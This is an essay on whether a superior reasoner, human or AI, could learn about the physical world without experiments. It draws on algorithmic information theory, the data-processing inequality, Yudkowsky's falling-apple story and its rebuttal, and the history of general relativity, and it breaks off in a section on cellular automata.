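# Incompressibility of the physical world as a limit on reasoning without experiment

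## The claim and what it means for the world to be compressible

Science and engineering advance through reasoning and empirical work, which covers experiments, measurements, trials, prototypes and use in the field. People disagree about how much of the empirical work a good enough reasoner, human or machine, could skip. Most of the recent argument is about artificial intelligence, because an AI that could skip experiments would transform medicine and industry far sooner than one that had to wait for their results. In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave sceptics a word for what they reject. Thinkism is the belief that one only has to think about a problem smartly enough to solve it.

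Kelly was answering people who expect a Singularity, a point of unprecedented technological progress driven by self-improving machines. In the scenario he quotes, a smarter-than-human AI absorbs the internet's idle computing power within hours and works out how to design artificial proteins in a few hours more. It then orders proteins by email from commercial laboratories, and two days later it has a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly does not doubt that such an AI could exist, but he objects that the scenario is based on confusing intelligence with work. He writes that no amount of thinking will discover how the cell ages, and that nobody could figure out how the human body works by reading and contemplating the whole scientific literature. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulation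 does not avoid the delay either, because people have to check a simulated cell against a real one, which still runs at its own pace.

The argument here combines two complaints, that the information is missing and that collecting it takes what Kelly calls "calendar time". These are separate problems, since a ten-year trial is slow even if it is the only one the reasoner needs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has since listed both the need for data and the speed of the outside world among the limits on what extra intelligence can achieve.

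*Think Twice* (2013), a reply, separates two questions: how much data a given agent needs to reach a given conclusion, and whether experiments could go faster than people now run them. On the first, it cites inventions that came long after their ingredients were available. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed for a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight took place in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but microscopes good enough to show cells arrived more than two thousand years after the first lenses. These cases show that people fail to draw conclusions available to them, but the examples were identified in hindsight. A clever Roman would have had to distinguish the balloon from many equally plausible devices that do not fly, and the obvious way to do that was to build some of them.

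On speed, the respondent lists four routes: run each experiment faster, run it more efficiently, run many at once, and choose the useful ones to begin with. One robotic system that *Think Twice* describes tests 1,536 chemical compounds in a single cycle, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. The Second World War is another exhibit. Six years produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers, perhaps three to four times the pre-war rate of innovation, though the respondent admits that the factor is subjective. (Much of that speed came from money and staff, which are not the same thing as intelligence, although an AI able to copy itself would have plenty of staff.)

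The reply accepts that experiments are necessary, and says that chemistry and biology took millions of them. Its central claim is that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to uncover. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a result, divided by the number another method needs to reach the same result. Here it would be 100, but that figure is a supposition and does not come from an actual case. Kelly has no doubt that a super AI would speed up science, and adds that it would ask questions no human would. So the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Even a sympathetic reader, in an online discussion of *Think Twice*, thought it worth asking where intelligence works worst, and named particle accelerators, the weather and stock market crashes.

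The sceptical claim has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, most domains have no usable regularities, so the only way to learn an outcome is to produce it and observe it. In the weak form, the regularities exist, but finding them and applying them to a case takes data that somebody has to gather. Kelly's essay mostly supports the weak form. Kelly writes, "We don't have enough proper data", and more data would help only if there were regularities to find.

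Taken literally, the strong form of the claim would rule out learning from experiments as well as reasoning without them. An engineer tests one beam to learn about the next thousand, which works only if the beams have something in common. In a domain with no regularities, an experiment would reveal nothing beyond its own result. A defensible version has to be the weaker claim that most regularities are local, each covering a narrow range of cases, so that a reasoner needs very many of them to cover a whole domain. This is still a serious claim, and judging it requires a way to measure how much regularity a body of facts contains.

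### Compression and the counting argument

Mathematicians have such a measure. Chaitin (1975), in *Randomness and Mathematical Proof*, introduces it with two series of binary digits:

01010101010101010101

01101100110111100010

The top series is "01" repeated ten times. Its next digits are easy to guess, and a computer could print a million digits of it from an instruction hardly longer than the one for twenty. The bottom series has no obvious rule, and the shortest instruction for producing it seems to be one that lists every digit. Each digit added to such a series makes the instruction one digit longer.

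The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, traces the idea to Ray Solomonoff in 1964, Andrey Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1966, who reached it independently. A string is compressible if its complexity is well below its length. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* explains that incompressible strings have no patterns, because any pattern could be used to shorten the description. The term applies more loosely to the world, where a domain has compressible structure if some regularity lets many facts about it follow from a much shorter description. Serendip Studio's *Gregory Chaitin*, a set of notes on Chaitin's work, similarly describes a scientific theory as a compression of observed facts.

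An old worry about measuring simplicity is that the result depends on notation. An essay in the review Inference recounts how Hermann Weyl ran into this problem. An equation gets shorter if a Bessel function can be written as a single symbol, and nobody had settled which symbols to allow. Kolmogorov complexity mostly solves this problem. A universal computer can imitate any other computer if the program begins with a fixed-length label identifying the machine to imitate. Switching languages therefore changes the complexity of every string by at most a constant. That constant hardly matters for a string of a billion digits, but it matters a lot for a string of twenty, so Chaitin's pair illustrates the idea but proves nothing by itself.

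Few strings can be compressed by more than a few bits, as Bédard shows by counting programs. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits. Shortening one by at least k bits requires a program of at most n − k bits that outputs it. There is one program of length zero, two of length one, four of length two, and so on up to 2^(n−k) of length n − k, which makes 2^(n−k+1) − 1 in all. Each program outputs at most one string, so the share of strings that can be shortened this much is below 1 in 2^(k−1). For k = 20, a saving of less than three letters of ordinary text, the share is below 1 in 524,288. This bound does not depend on the string's length. The real share is lower still, because many short programs never finish, output strings of the wrong length, or duplicate one another's output.

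The result holds even with background knowledge. Bédard also defines the complexity of a string x *given* another string y as the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine can consult y. Access to y can lengthen this program by at most a constant, since a program may ignore y. The counting argument applies unchanged to any fixed y, so even if y is the entire scientific literature, almost every possible x still needs a program about as long as x itself.

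This conditional measure is probably the best tool for the whole dispute, since everyone reasons with some prior knowledge. It also explains an example in *Think Twice*. In one study, half the respondents recognised a portrait of Napoleon that was 6 pixels by 7, about 168 bits of information. *Think Twice* takes this as a hint that scientific breakthroughs might need less data than people suppose. But the viewers already knew Napoleon's face and needed the 168 bits only to pick it out from the other faces they remembered. Someone who had never seen a picture of him would have learned next to nothing about his features. A little data is very useful when the answer is already on a list of candidates, so its usefulness in a new field depends on how good that list is.

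In general, nobody can establish that a particular body of data is incompressible. Bédard proves that no program computes Kolmogorov complexity, using a version of an old paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase which itself describes the number in nineteen. If a program did compute it, one could add a few instructions to go through all strings in order and output the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Writing the number one million into the program takes only about 41 bits in the coding that Bédard uses. If the remaining instructions took 1,000 bits, a program of 1,041 bits would output a string that by assumption no program under a million bits can output, which is a contradiction, so no program that computes Kolmogorov complexity can exist.

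We can still approach the complexity from above. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the procedure: run all programs side by side, shortest first, and whenever one outputs the string, record its length as a new upper limit. Producing a short description proves that a string is compressible, but in general nobody can prove that a description is the shortest. A believer in hidden simplicity can therefore prove a case by producing the simple theory, while a sceptic can only point to how long and hard people have searched, which is evidence but not proof. This asymmetry doesn't support the believer's view, because nobody can rule out a shorter description even for strings that came from tossing a coin.

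The counting argument does not settle the question in the sceptic's favour. It shows that almost no strings compress when all possible strings are counted equally, but physical data are not picked uniformly at random from those strings. Nearly every possible arrangement of pixels looks like static on an untuned television, yet almost no photographs do. Tables of planetary positions fill volumes, and astronomers recover them from a short set of equations and a few starting numbers.

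The fact that physics compresses very well also doesn't show that the typical domain does, because textbooks collect the successes. A field in which people looked for short laws and found none leaves less to put in a textbook. We can learn how common usable structure is only from what happened when people tried to calculate things in engineering, materials, biology and forecasting.

The theorem also fits the dispute poorly because Kolmogorov complexity concerns exact reproduction of data. A strain gauge on a bridge yields a long record whose final digits are mostly noise, which no theory will ever compress. But an engineer wants to know whether the bridge will stand, and that can follow from a short calculation even if the record as a whole is incompressible.

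### Laws, calculations and particular facts

Kolmogorov complexity also does not account for running time. A program counts as short however long it takes to finish, so it may be useless to a reasoner who needs an answer this year. Bédard gives the example of a program of a few lines that checks the even numbers greater than two in order and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Deciding whether it ever halts means deciding the Goldbach conjecture, and the program's shortness does not help with that.

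People who call the world compressible or incompressible may be talking about any of three things. The first is whether the laws are short. The second is whether someone can calculate the consequences of the laws with little effort. This is required for a shortcut, which is a way to learn an outcome by reasoning or calculation with less effort than it takes to produce and observe it. The third is whether the particular facts are known: the constants in the laws, the system's starting state, and its history since then.

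Suppose a metallurgist melts several metals together in proportions that nobody has tried, and wants to know how many cycles of loading a turbine blade made from the alloy will survive before it cracks. The quantum mechanics of electrons and atomic nuclei fits on a page, and nobody expects a new alloy to add a line to it. Calculating the blade's lifetime from those laws is much harder. A gram of nickel contains about 10^22 atoms, the effort of solving the equations exactly grows explosively with the number of electrons, and the crack depends on how vast numbers of atoms behave together. Approximations exist, and some are very good, but researchers have to check each one against measurements before they can trust it. The metallurgist also doesn't know most of the relevant facts about this particular blade, such as how much sulphur was in the melt, how fast the ingot cooled, where the casting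 left a pore, and how deep a scratch the machinist made. None of these facts follow from the laws.

The same metallurgist can estimate the alloy's density with a quick calculation, since it usually lies close to an average of its ingredients' densities. The same alloy is thus compressible for one purpose and nearly incompressible for another, a difference that a statement about "materials" in general leaves out.

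Separating the three questions also shows where more intelligence would help. If a law is missing, a better theorist may guess it, though the guess will need checking. If calculation is the obstacle, better algorithms and bigger computers may remove it, except for computationally irreducible processes, where no method finds the outcome in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. If the particular facts are missing, people cannot get them by thinking alone. But they can work out which of a thousand unknown facts matter and measure only those, or redesign the job so that the facts no longer matter, as when a foundry switches to a cleaner melting process and no longer has to worry about the sulphur.

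Kelly's examples involve different obstacles. Subatomic physics has the shortest laws of any field, yet it needs the largest machines because physicists lack either the law itself or the evidence to choose between short candidate laws. The ageing cell looks more like the blade, because the underlying chemistry is familiar but people don't know which of a great many reactions matter, in which tissue, and after what history. The cell's slow metabolism is a third obstacle, since it makes observations take a long time and would do so even if biology had a theory as tidy as mechanics.

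A reader who commented on a later reposting of Kelly's essay thought the distinction between thinking and experimenting was disappearing. The reader argued that economists, biologists and astrophysicists already work with digital twins, which are detailed computer models of real systems, and that experimenting on such a model is a form of thinking. That seems right about calculation, but it doesn't explain where the model's numbers come from, and the reader conceded that a model is not the same as the reality it represents.

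In a 2026 online forum discussion, one commenter drew a related distinction between two kinds of knowledge. Knowledge like mathematics is highly compressible, and anyone who reasons well enough can reach it from any starting point. Knowledge like biology or history is endlessly detailed, learned largely by memorising, and of limited use outside the cases it came from. The commenter's test is whether a person could recover a deleted piece of knowledge from the rest of what they know. A mathematician who forgets a theorem can prove it again, but someone who forgets the order of events in a war or the sequence of a gene cannot easily reconstruct it. In Bédard's terms, the missing piece has low complexity given everything else the person knows in the first case, and high complexity in the second.

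A single field can contain both kinds of knowledge. Physics has constants, such as the mass of the electron, that physicists measure because no accepted theory derives them. Biology has the genetic code, a small table that covers nearly every living thing. But the distinction does show where the commenter disagrees with people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who has claimed that a superintelligence watching a webcam would have general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. The commenter took him to mean that the knowledge that would make an AI dangerous is of the mathematical kind, especially fundamental physics, and that there is not very much of it.

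The commenter also thought that large AI models are evidence for the other view, because much of what they store looks like detail about our particular world and its history. Another participant objected that size proves little, since a bigger network may just give training more room to search for a simple solution. A third answered that nobody can prune a well-trained language model far without making it worse, because beyond each general rule, another regularity or fact still improves its predictions. If that is correct, it is decent evidence about text but only weak evidence about alloys and cells, because a model that predicts text has to match what people wrote, down to names and dates, whereas the metallurgist needs one number about one blade.

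## What can be inferred from data already in hand

Suppose the metallurgist has an ultrasound scan of the turbine blade and wants to know whether the casting contains a pore. A skilled analyst will learn more from the scan than a novice, but information theory gives an exact limit on what anyone can learn from it.

The mutual information between two quantities is the amount by which learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. Its unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely. Write W for the fact about the world, X for the data, and Y for anything that somebody works out from the data, such as an estimate, a theory or a simulation. The data-processing inequality is then

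I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

In words, a conclusion cannot carry more information about the world than the data behind it. The proof is short. We can add up the information that X and Y jointly carry about W by starting with either of them:

I(X; W) + I(Y; W | X) = I(Y; W) + I(X; W | Y)

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Y came from X alone, so someone who already knows X learns nothing more about W from Y, and I(Y; W | X) is zero. Since I(X; W | Y) cannot be negative, the inequality follows. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the rule also covers processing that involves chance, so random guessing cannot add information about W.

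Suppose that half of all castings like this blade have a pore, and that the scanner reports only "pore" or "no pore" and is right nine times in ten. Knowing for certain whether the blade has a pore would take 1 bit of information, and the scanner's report supplies about 0.53. Further reasoning about the report cannot raise that figure. A second scan raises the total to about 0.74 bits if its errors are independent of the first scan's, but adds nothing if it repeats the same errors.

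X is all the data the reasoner has, including the scientific literature and the records of other blades. The late invention of the hot-air balloon suggests that people leave much of this data unused. The inequality sets an upper limit on what can be inferred from X, but most of the dispute is about how far short of that limit people fall, which the inequality doesn't show.

### What computation adds

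Read strictly, the inequality makes thinking look pointless, because a conclusion can contain no more information than the data it came from. Finzi and colleagues illustrate the puzzle with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It started with only the rules and a learning algorithm, both short, and ended with superhuman play and megabytes of learned numbers. Yet the Kolmogorov complexity of the finished network is hardly greater than that of the rules and the training program, since running the program on the rules produces the network.

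The puzzle disappears once we count computing time, which the standard measures of information ignore just as Kolmogorov complexity does. For an observer with unlimited time, the rules of chess already settle how to play. Finzi and colleagues define a measure for observers with a limited budget, which they call epiplexity. Consider only programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within T steps, and pick the program P* that minimises

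|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the expectation E[...] is the average number of bits still needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. Epiplexity is the length of P*, the amount of structure that an observer with this budget can usefully learn. The remaining bits under P* are the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer. A string of alternating zeros and ones has little of either. Coin tosses have a lot of entropy and almost no epiplexity. An encrypted file looks like coin tosses to anyone without the key, but the key holder can quickly turn it into readable text.

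The same paper measures this on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that update step by step, each according to its own colour and that of its two neighbours. There are only 256 possible rules, so all of them are equally short. The researchers trained language models to look at a random row of 64 cells and predict it 48 steps later. Under rule 15 the models learned the pattern almost at once and there was little to learn. Under rule 30 they made no progress at all. Under rule 54 they kept improving as they used more computing power, and picked up a great deal of structure on the way. The length of a law is therefore a poor guide to how much a limited reasoner can learn by working through its consequences. (The two methods that Finzi and colleagues use to estimate epiplexity differ severalfold, but they mostly rank datasets in the same order.)

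General relativity had consequences its author had not seen. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) recounts how Albert Einstein published the theory's equations in 1915 and applied them to the whole universe two years later. He found that they did not allow a universe that contains matter and stays the same size, so he added a term, the cosmological constant, to force a static solution. In 1929 Edwin Hubble established that the light of distant galaxies is stretched in proportion to their distance, which means the universe is expanding, as the original equations implied.

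Physicists could derive the expansion of the universe without observing a galaxy. A more careful calculation would have given further reason to doubt a static universe, because Einstein's static solution is unstable, and the slightest disturbance would set it expanding or collapsing. But the equations of general relativity are consistent with or without the cosmological constant, and both versions allow an expanding universe, so it took a telescope to find out what the universe actually does. The example illustrates what reasoning can do in general. It can turn information that somebody already has into a form they can use, and it can show which observation to make next.

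### How many experiments a perfect reasoner needs

A good reasoner who has exhausted the data in hand can still need fewer experiments by choosing each one well. Suppose 1,024 equally likely hypotheses remain, exactly one of them is true, and each experiment gives a reliable yes or no. If every experiment can split the remaining hypotheses in half, 10 experiments are enough. If each experiment can test only one hypothesis, the search takes about 512 experiments on average and at most 1,023.

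No reasoner can guarantee an answer in fewer than 10 yes/no experiments. Nine experiments have only 512 possible sets of results, so at least two hypotheses would share the same set. Testing one hypothesis at a time is slow because the answer is nearly always no, and an expected answer carries little information. The first such test yields about 0.011 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a test that splits the hypotheses evenly. Noise increases the number of experiments needed. If each experiment gives the right answer only 90% of the time, it supplies at most 0.53 bits on average, and becoming nearly certain takes an average of at least about 19 experiments.

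Whether a test can split the possibilities evenly depends on the problem. A laboratory looking for one infected blood sample among 1,024 can mix drops from half of them and test the mixture, which halves the number of candidates. Someone trying to open a lock with ten two-way switches also faces 1,024 possibilities. If the lock opens only when all ten are right and gives no other sign, each failed attempt rules out a single setting, and greater intelligence offers no better method. If every switch clicks when it is in the right position, ten flips are enough. The acceleration factor between the two locks is about 100, the same figure that *Think Twice* supposes for a higher intelligence, but here it comes from how the lock works. A clever locksmith can notice clicks that others have missed, but if the lock is silent, thinking can't supply the missing information.

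In 2005, Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines proved a closely related result about how many experiments it takes, in the worst case, to work out which of N variables directly cause which others. It takes N − 1 experiments if each can randomise only one variable, and log₂ N, rounded down, plus 1 if each can randomise any number at once. For 1,024 variables, that means 1,023 experiments with the first method and 11 with the second.

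Giving each of the 1,024 variables a different label of ten binary digits shows where the saving comes from. One round of observation without interference shows which pairs are directly linked, but often not which way the link runs. Ten experiments follow, one per digit, each randomising every variable whose label has a 1 in that place. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for each linked pair, at least one experiment randomises one variable but not the other, which reveals the direction of the link.

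The theorem assumes that no unmeasured factor influences two of the measured variables, that there are no feedback loops, and that the way researchers picked their samples does not distort the results. These are strong assumptions; living cells, for example, are full of feedback. Each experiment must also be large enough to detect every dependence, so 11 experiments could involve a very large number of measurements. Researchers must also be able to set hundreds of variables independently at the same time, which is realistic for a computer program's settings but much less so for a mouse's genes.

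More observations aren't always enough to distinguish two hypotheses. Suppose the levels of two proteins, A and B, rise and fall together in tissue samples. A may stimulate B, or B may stimulate A. In simple models, both hypotheses predict exactly the same statistics, so a million more samples would measure the correlation more precisely but leave the direction just as uncertain. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether any amount of the available kind of data could distinguish two hypotheses. In the notation of the data-processing inequality, I(X; W) is zero when X is the data and W is the direction of the effect, so any conclusion drawn from the data also carries no information about the direction. A short experiment that blocks protein A and measures B would show which hypothesis is right.

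### The webcam and the falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim about the webcam comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story that makes an argument. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars begin to change brightness one at a time, about once a second, in a binary pattern aimed at Earth. After a month and a half there are 4,194,304 bits, which seem to form a grid. After years of work, the two leading theories are that the grid is a projection of objects in five-dimensional space and that it encodes a cellular automaton. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and physicists start to infer how the objects move. They revise their equations after a third grid and learn little from a fourth, and after that the grids look almost exactly as expected.

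Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of the evidence of his senses. He hedges the webcam claim slightly, saying that by the third frame general relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" but would be under direct consideration. He accepts that each new bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, the same rule that requires 10 experiments for 1,024 hypotheses. But he argues that this limit is vastly higher than anything people achieve.

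The case for this view depends on the laws of physics being expressible as a short program. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of reasoning that considers every hypothesis a computer could simulate and halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit in its program. If the program for general relativity is 10,000 bits longer than the program for some cruder theory, it starts out 2^10,000 times less likely, but 10,000 bits of evidence in its favour would make up the difference. A single uncompressed colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits. If the laws of physics are as short as Yudkowsky thinks, that seems to be more than enough data.

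One detail in the story supports the opposing view, that the available data limits what reasoning can settle. Brilliant people studied the first grid for ten years and could not choose between the five-dimensional space and the automaton. They were able to discard the leading automaton theories after seeing the first 128 bits of the second grid, which took about two minutes of starlight.

In 2023 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a long reply to the paragraph about the apple. titotal grants that the equations are not long and that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a lot, such as that there are objects, that they exist in three dimensions, and that they accelerate as they fall. But the returns diminish quickly. Once the superintelligence has established that the apple accelerates steadily, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

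The main objection is about identifiability, although titotal does not use the word. In Newton's theory all masses attract one another. Yet a video of two falling apples shows them moving down side by side and not towards each other, which on its face is evidence against the theory. The attraction between them is far too weak to see. For two apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, Newton's formula gives a force of

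6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (titotal's figure of 2 × 10⁻¹² is too small by a factor of about 13.) In ten seconds of otherwise empty space, each apple would move 1.3 nanometres, and the two would take roughly 30 hours to meet, not the five days titotal gives. Even with these corrections, the ten-second movement is too small for the webcam to detect. If one pixel covers half a millimetre, the movement is nearly 400,000 times smaller than a pixel. titotal puts the force of a gentle breeze on an apple at about 0.02 newtons, some seven billion times the attraction between the apples, and air flowing around two neighbouring apples might push them together by itself.

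In 1798, Henry Cavendish detected the gravitational attraction between objects in a room. He needed a lead ball of about 160 kg, a delicate torsion balance, and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal remarks that this kind of experiment does not happen by accident.

The video also fits many other explanations. The ground might exert a constant pull on everything, the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. To get to Newton's law, the reasoner has to suppose that an object out of view is some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything on screen, with its centre millions of times farther away. Even then, a force that weakens with the square of distance looks the same as one that weakens with the cube, because the apple's distance from the centre of the Earth hardly changes.

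General relativity is harder still to infer. Near the Earth's surface, it changes Newton's predictions for a falling apple by roughly one part in a billion. The reasoner doesn't know the strength of gravity in advance, so a tiny adjustment to its assumed value would hide even that difference. The historical evidence came from Mercury, whose orbit's long axis turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 arcseconds a century, or just over a hundredth of a degree. (titotal gives 38, which was Urbain Le Verrier's estimate in 1859.) Astronomers needed generations of telescope observations to find this discrepancy.

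The argument from short programs omits most of what the program has to do. To output the frames, it must reproduce the lens, the sensor's colour coding, the lighting, the shape of the apple and the wind, and nearly all of the 7.4 million bits are needed to specify these things. Bits are evidence for Einstein over Newton only if the two theories assign them different probabilities. Here the probabilities are practically the same, so the simpler theory is still favoured, as it was before the data.

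A defender can answer that the program need not describe the lens and the apple separately. It could simulate a whole universe from simple laws and then point to the place where this apple falls. Anything in the picture, even the existence of apples, might then be likelier under one set of laws than another. Yudkowsky suggests something like this when he asks the reader to imagine simulating all possible universes with simple physics. This works in principle, and the data-processing inequality does not forbid it, but it takes unlimited computing power. titotal also gives a good reason to doubt that the picture must contain the physics. The two images in the post, one of an apple and one of grass, are computer graphics, drawn by software that includes neither theory of gravity. A drawing program is therefore another hypothesis that fits the data, and it may well be shorter.

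Having general relativity under consideration could mean only that the theory is somewhere on the list of hypotheses. Solomonoff induction meets that standard before the camera is even on, because its list includes every computable theory from the start. It could also mean giving the theory enough probability to act on, and the apple doesn't supply the evidence for that. Only this stricter meaning matters for the speed of science, and under it titotal seems to me clearly right about the webcam.

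 titotal also accepts that a real AI would have far more to go on than a few frames, and that with the same information as physicists it could work out the laws much faster than they did.

### What Einstein had to go on

A more realistic question is what a superb reasoner could have done with everything physicists knew shortly before general relativity. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper from a researcher at Google DeepMind, examines the history to identify what an AI would have had to supply. It reports no experiment.

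Newton's theory of gravity had one known failure, the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet they named Vulcan. This was a sensible guess, since they had found Neptune in 1846 by the same reasoning from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The two anomalies looked alike in the data, but explaining Mercury's orbit turned out to require a new law of gravity rather than a new planet.

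What bothered Einstein was a conflict between theories. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, while electromagnetism works through fields, and special relativity, which he published in 1905, has no place for instant action. He also took seriously an old coincidence. The mass that resists being pushed and the mass that gravity acts on are equal, which is why all bodies fall alike, and by then experiments had confirmed it to about one part in a billion. In Newton's theory this is just a fact. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person in free fall feels no gravity, and that somebody in a closed box accelerating through space would see dropped objects fall exactly as they do on Earth. He made this a principle, that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. (It is titotal's spaceship again. The ambiguity that stops the webcam from establishing Newton's law is the one that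 Einstein built his theory on.)

The rest took eight years. Einstein worked with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann to express the principle in the geometry of curved spacetime, and by 1913 they had nearly the right equations. They rejected these equations because they wrongly believed that Newton's law did not follow from them for weak, unchanging fields. Einstein spent two years on an inferior version before he went back to the earlier approach. On 18 November 1915 he announced that his revised equations gave the right orbit for Mercury, and he presented the final form a week later.

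Zahavy concludes that data compression cannot explain Einstein's discovery of general relativity. An AI looking for the simplest account of the observations would have found that the errors in Newton's theory were close to zero, and would have had no reason to change the theory of space and time. It would more likely have proposed an extra planet to explain the errors. Zahavy thinks a current language model could plausibly derive the equations from Einstein's starting assumptions, but could not come up with the assumptions, because he reached them by imagining physical sensations that such a model has never had.

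Observations did not determine general relativity, but they contributed more to it than Zahavy concludes. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass had been measured precisely, and special relativity rested on decades of work on light and electricity. By Zahavy's account, the 1913 version's failure to explain Mercury's orbit was one reason Einstein turned against it. Someone compressing all of physics, not only planetary orbits, would have had a reason to look for a theory in which the equality of the two masses is not a coincidence.

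*The Coherence Principle* (2026) considers how well general relativity would have fitted with the physics that experiments had confirmed by 1900 and by 1915. The theory would have looked very unlikely in 1900, but better than Newton's theory in 1915, once special relativity was established. This reconstruction relies on hindsight, as the paper acknowledges, but it shows that measurements can change what counts as a simple or natural theory within fifteen years.

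Einstein's principles were also not enough to single out his theory. In 1913 Gunnar Nordström published a rival that was also compatible with special relativity, had simpler equations, and made all bodies fall alike. It predicts that Mercury's orbit should drift in the wrong direction, which already counted against it, and that the Sun should not bend starlight, which the 1919 eclipse measurements contradicted. Einstein's theory gave the 43 arcseconds with no adjustable number, so that one small figure was strong evidence, much like the few pixels of Napoleon's portrait.

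### Attempts to repeat the discovery

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has suggested a test to settle whether an AI system can infer a new theory from existing knowledge. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a version in which the system receives all knowledge from before 1911 and must produce the 1915 theory of general relativity by itself.

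Einstein published his idea about gravity and acceleration in 1907, so a library that stops at 1911 already includes the step that Zahavy considers out of reach for a language model. The remaining work is mostly finding the right equations, which Zahavy thinks a model could do. Passing the test would be remarkable, but it would not show that a machine can come up with that idea.

Michael Hla has trained language models with earlier cut-offs. Hla trained one first on 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900, and then on physics texts. The next step used reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, to train it to reason about experiments that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the description of one version, reports a score of 0.58 on a physics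 evaluation and says a later version did better. A related model, *GPT-1905*, has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text from before 1905.

A score of this kind falls short of a rediscovery. The model is given a troublesome experiment and told that it is troublesome, and whoever chose the experiment already knew the explanation. Picking the photoelectric effect out of hundreds of small puzzles was a large part of the original achievement. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because these models are tiny by current standards and a model of the same size trained on modern text would also struggle with theoretical physics. The supply of old text is limited. *Introducing talkie* presents a larger model, with 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, but its texts run to the end of 1930, long after newspapers had covered general relativity.

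A broader protocol, the Einstein Test, appeared in May 2026. A committee would choose a historical breakthrough, without telling the AI's developers in advance which one, and gather what people knew before it. The committee would give the system the problem as it stood at the time, without pointing to clues that are obvious only in hindsight. Experts acting as research assistants would supply the result of any experiment the system requested that was possible in the period. To pass, the system would have to produce something formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

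This test has so far only been proposed, but because it allows experiments, it is more useful for the present dispute than a test on a fixed library. A system could pass by requesting a great many results, which would be consistent with Kevin Kelly's view. Comparing the number of experiments it requested with the number that scientists of the time carried out would directly measure the acceleration factor.

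In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) review what AI has contributed to physics, without running a test. They sort discoveries into new solutions, new equations, and new principles or mathematical frameworks, and find plenty of AI work of the first two kinds but none of the third. They think the difficulty lies in judging which of many new ideas is worth years of work, a skill that researchers seldom write down and models therefore have little chance to learn from text. They don't attribute the gap to a lack of creativity, and their counterexamples include an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane.

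The Erdős result weakens Zahavy's claim that language models are structurally incapable of such leaps. But it comes from mathematics, where the axioms already determine the answer and finding it takes only computation. In physics, a system also has to find out which of several consistent theories describes the world.

Shalyt and colleagues suggest building artificial worlds with hidden laws and testing whether an AI can find them, alongside historical tests like the one Hassabis proposed. If a system succeeds at both but still produces nothing comparable about the real world, the obstacle may be that the remaining theories are too complicated or that nobody can test them. This comparison would be more informative about fundamental physics than about alloys and cells, because relativity is close to the best case for pure thought: the law is short, its predecessors had passed very precise tests,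 and telescope observations of Mercury's orbit had already revealed a discrepancy.

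## Systems whose rules are known but whose outcomes must be computed step by step

Suppose a physicist knows a system's exact starting state and the deterministic law that governs it. The physicist has all the information needed to predict what will happen, but still has to compute it. If the process is computationally irreducible, that takes about as many steps as the process itself. Cellular automata, the rows of black and white cells on which Finzi and colleagues trained their language models, are the usual systems for studying this. Their rules are short, and the starting row doesn't have to be measured.

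### Two short rules

A cell and its two neighbours can have eight patterns, and a rule gives the cell's next colour for each, which is why there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Reading the eight results as a binary number gives the rule its name. With 1 for black and 0 for white, Rules 90 and 30 are:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
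| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 90 makes a cell black if exactly one of its neighbours was black. Under Rule 30 a cell takes its left neighbour's colour if the cell and its right neighbour were both white, and the opposite colour otherwise. From a single black cell, the first four steps are:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 000010000 |
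| 1 | 000101000 | 000111000 |
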